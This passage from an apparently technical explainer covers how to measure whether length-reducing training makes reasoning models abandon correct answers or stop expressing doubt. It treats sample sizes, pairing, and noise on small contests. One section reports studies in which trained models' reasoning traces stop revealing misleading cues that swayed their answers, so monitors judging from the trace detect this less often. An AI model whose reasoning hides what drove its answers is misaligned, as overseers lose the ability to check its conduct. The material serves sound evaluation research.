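Shorter traces can make abandonment appear to fall when it hasn't. If the developer forces an answer every 512 tokens, a 4,000-token trace has seven chances to be right by luck, while a 2,000-token trace has only three. Repeating the count with the same number of evenly spaced forced answers in every trace would show how much of the drop comes from this difference.

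The sampling settings should also stay the same. When Zhou and colleagues raised the temperature to 0.9, the measured abandonment rate fell from 2.1 to 1.2 percent. The drop may be partly chance, but it is nearly as large as the effect of a successful fix. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise in the results, because that changes the model's behaviour and can bias the score.

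### How many traces the test needs

Suppose a developer hopes to cut abandonment from 3.4 percent, the rate Zhou and colleagues measured, to 1.7 percent. If every trace is independent, Miller's sample-size formula reduces to

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two rates and $n$ is the number of traces per model. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 percent. The 0.84 gives the test 80 percent *power*, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop of this size if it is real. The result is about 1,350 traces per model.

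But traces for the same problem aren't independent, because much of the abandonment happens on a few problems. With eight traces per problem, Zhou and colleagues found that the number of abandoned answers per problem varied 2.6 times as much as it would if every problem had the same risk. Multiplying by 2.6 gives about 3,500 traces, or 440 problems with eight traces each. Their estimate, from slightly fewer traces, had a confidence interval of 2.4 to 4.5 percent.

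*Pairing* reduces the requirement. Instead of comparing two overall rates, the developer averages each model's traces for a problem, subtracts one average from the other, and analyses these differences. A problem that often causes abandonment before training will probably still do so afterwards, and subtraction removes much of this shared variation. In Miller's notation, the variance of the difference between the models falls by

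$$\frac{2\,\text{Cov}(x_A, x_B)}{n}$$

where $x_A$ and $x_B$ are the two models' true rates on a problem and $n$ is now the number of problems. The table applies his formula to abandonment. It assumes that traces are as strongly clustered in both models as in the data from Zhou and colleagues. The last column also assumes a correlation of 0.5 between the models' rates on the same problem, a value Miller uses for illustration.

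| Traces per problem | Problems needed without pairing | Problems needed with pairing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,350 | 1,200 |
| 4 | 570 | 420 |
| 8 | 440 | 290 |
| 16 | 370 | 230 |
| Unlimited | 310 | 160 |

Sampling more traces helps a lot at first, but it can't replace having enough different problems. Each difficulty level also needs its own calculation, because an effect that is clear overall may be too small to detect within one level.

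Pairing and averaging over many answers also help in ordinary accuracy comparisons. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, uses the example of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. In an unpaired comparison with one answer per problem, a model with about 50 percent accuracy needs a lead of about 11 points to be significantly better than another. With pairing and averaging, a lead of 2 to 4 points is enough.

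*evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that handles clustered traces and estimates how many problems a test needs. It also corrects for multiple comparisons. Without that correction, a developer who tries five fixes is likely to pick one that scored well by chance.

### Contests with 30 problems

A developer can learn very little about abandonment at these rates from a 30-problem contest such as AIME. With one trace per problem, a model that abandons 3.4 percent of its traces would show no abandonment in 35 percent of runs, and a model with half that rate would show none in 60 percent. Even unlimited traces per problem wouldn't make up for having only 30 problems, unless the two models' rates were much more strongly correlated than the table assumes.

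A contest could be large enough if abandonment were far more common. Caldarella and colleagues reported a rate of 33 percent on AIME 2025. To detect a fall to half that rate, a developer would need only about 100 independent traces per model, or about 270 with the same clustering.

Accuracy on these contests is also very noisy. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) ran one model repeatedly, and its scores ranged from 60.0 to 80.0 percent on AIME 2024 and from 43.3 to 70.0 percent on AIME 2025. By Wang's rule of thumb, the standard error of the difference between two models is about

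$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

where $p$ is accuracy and $N$ is the number of problems. At 70 percent accuracy on 30 problems, this is 8.4 points, so with one answer per problem a difference has to exceed about 16 points to be significant. Many of the AIME results for the training fixes average several answers per problem, which helps, but differences of 2 or 3 points on a single contest are still weak evidence that a fix did anything.

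### Doubt that the model no longer writes

A fix can also make a model express less doubt without making it abandon fewer right answers. Suppose a model abandons 34 right answers before training and writes something like "wait" before 30 of those changes. After training, it still abandons 34 but writes such a phrase before only 5. Counting only these phrases would make the fix look successful, so developers can count answer changes both with and without them. Because a model may also stop stating the answers it considers, developers can make it answer partway through its reasoning as well as reading the answers it states.

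No published study seems to have made this comparison after a training fix. The closest evidence is about other influences that a model might leave out of its trace. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters with a token limit, a requested length, or a penalty relative to the group. They then added misleading cues to questions and had another model judge from the trace alone whether a cue had changed the answer.

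When the cue was the user's own opinion, the trained models' traces were up to 70 percent shorter but nearly as informative. Detection scores, which range from 0 to 1, fell by no more than 0.08. The results were worse for medical questions with a sentence such as "Most of your colleagues believe that A is the correct answer". At the tightest length target, 512 tokens, the score fell by more than 0.2 for all three models. Among Qwen3-8B's responses that gave the answer the cue suggested, the share in which the reader thought the model had ignored the cue rose from 6 to 40 percent. Some traces from Qwen3-4B still mentioned the cue, but as confirmation of a medical argument rather than the reason for the answer.

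The researchers also tested whether a trace helps a reader predict the model's answer to a similar question. They measured

$$\frac{a_{\text{trace}} - a_{\text{no}}}{1 - a_{\text{no}}}$$

where $a_{\text{trace}}$ and $a_{\text{no}}$ are the reader's accuracy with and without the trace. The score fell significantly in 11 of 15 settings. For Olmo 3, training with a requested length shortened the traces by about 70 percent and reduced the score from 38.4 to about 21 percent. But the group penalty made Qwen3-8B's traces 65 percent shorter and raised its score from 29.8 to 33.1 percent.

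Most of the losses came from less consistent answers, not from missing information. In a test on diabetes records, the original Olmo model named glucose as the main factor, and its answers almost always followed glucose. One trained version still named glucose, but its answers no longer followed it reliably. Developers can check for this by sampling several answers to each question and measuring how often they match, which takes little compute.

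*Drop the Act* (2026) measured "performative" reasoning, the padding a model writes after it has in effect settled on an answer. A length penalty produced the shortest traces on programming problems but raised the probe's performative score from 0.267 to 0.374. A separate judge that compared pairs of traces found almost no difference in padding between the penalised model and the baseline, so the increase may not be visible to a reader.

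### Doubt that the model should express

Sometimes a model should admit that it can't answer. In *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models questions whose answers weren't in the accompanying text and counted how often each model acknowledged this. The models in the L1 rows were trained with Aggarwal and Welleck's exact-length reward. Thinkless uses reinforcement learning to control how deeply the model reasons.

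| Model | Method | Acknowledged before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR, 1.5B | L1 | 51.0 | 34.6 |
| R1-distilled Qwen, 1.5B | Thinkless | 53.2 | 36.4 |
| R1-distilled Qwen, 7B | L1 | 60.2 | 56.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | L1 | 75.8 | 79.0 |

The smallest models lost the most, and the largest improved slightly, so shortening traces doesn't have to cause this loss. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that a reward for efficient reasoning made models from four families better at declining to answer questions that lacked necessary information, and shortened their traces on those questions by 56 percent.

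Training on traces with little doubt can lower accuracy much more than training on ordinary traces. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two copies of the 7-billion-parameter distilled R1 model, each on 800 of the model's own correct responses. The first copy was trained on ordinary responses. The second was trained on responses the model wrote with the solution in its prompt, so they contained few words like "wait" or "maybe". Accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 54.8 percent to 51.0 percent for the first copy and to 20.2 percent for the second. The missing doubt may not be the main cause of the larger drop, because the second set's responses were also much shorter, at about 2,000 tokens each instead of 12,000.

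*Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) reports similar losses in five models fine-tuned on their own correct traces with doubt suppressed. The 32-billion-parameter distilled R1 model fell from 80.0 to 43.3 percent on AIME 2024. The training also made models correct themselves less often, which would lower the wrong-to-right count.

A drop in written doubt can be harmless, though. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) examined 15,282 traces from 15 models and found that admitting uncertainty was often unrelated or negatively related to correctness. Confidence that matched the evidence was among the best signs of a correct answer.

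It is unclear how these fixes affect a model's stated confidence, because the relevant studies vary how long a model reasons in use, not how it is trained, and their results conflict. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) found that longer reasoning made stated confidence more accurate. In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash judged how confident experts were in climate statements, and its overconfidence grew from 6 to 21.3 percent as its reasoning budget rose from 0 to 384 tokens. A developer can measure a fix's effect by asking both checkpoints to state their confidence after each final answer, then checking whether right answers still get higher confidence than wrong ones.
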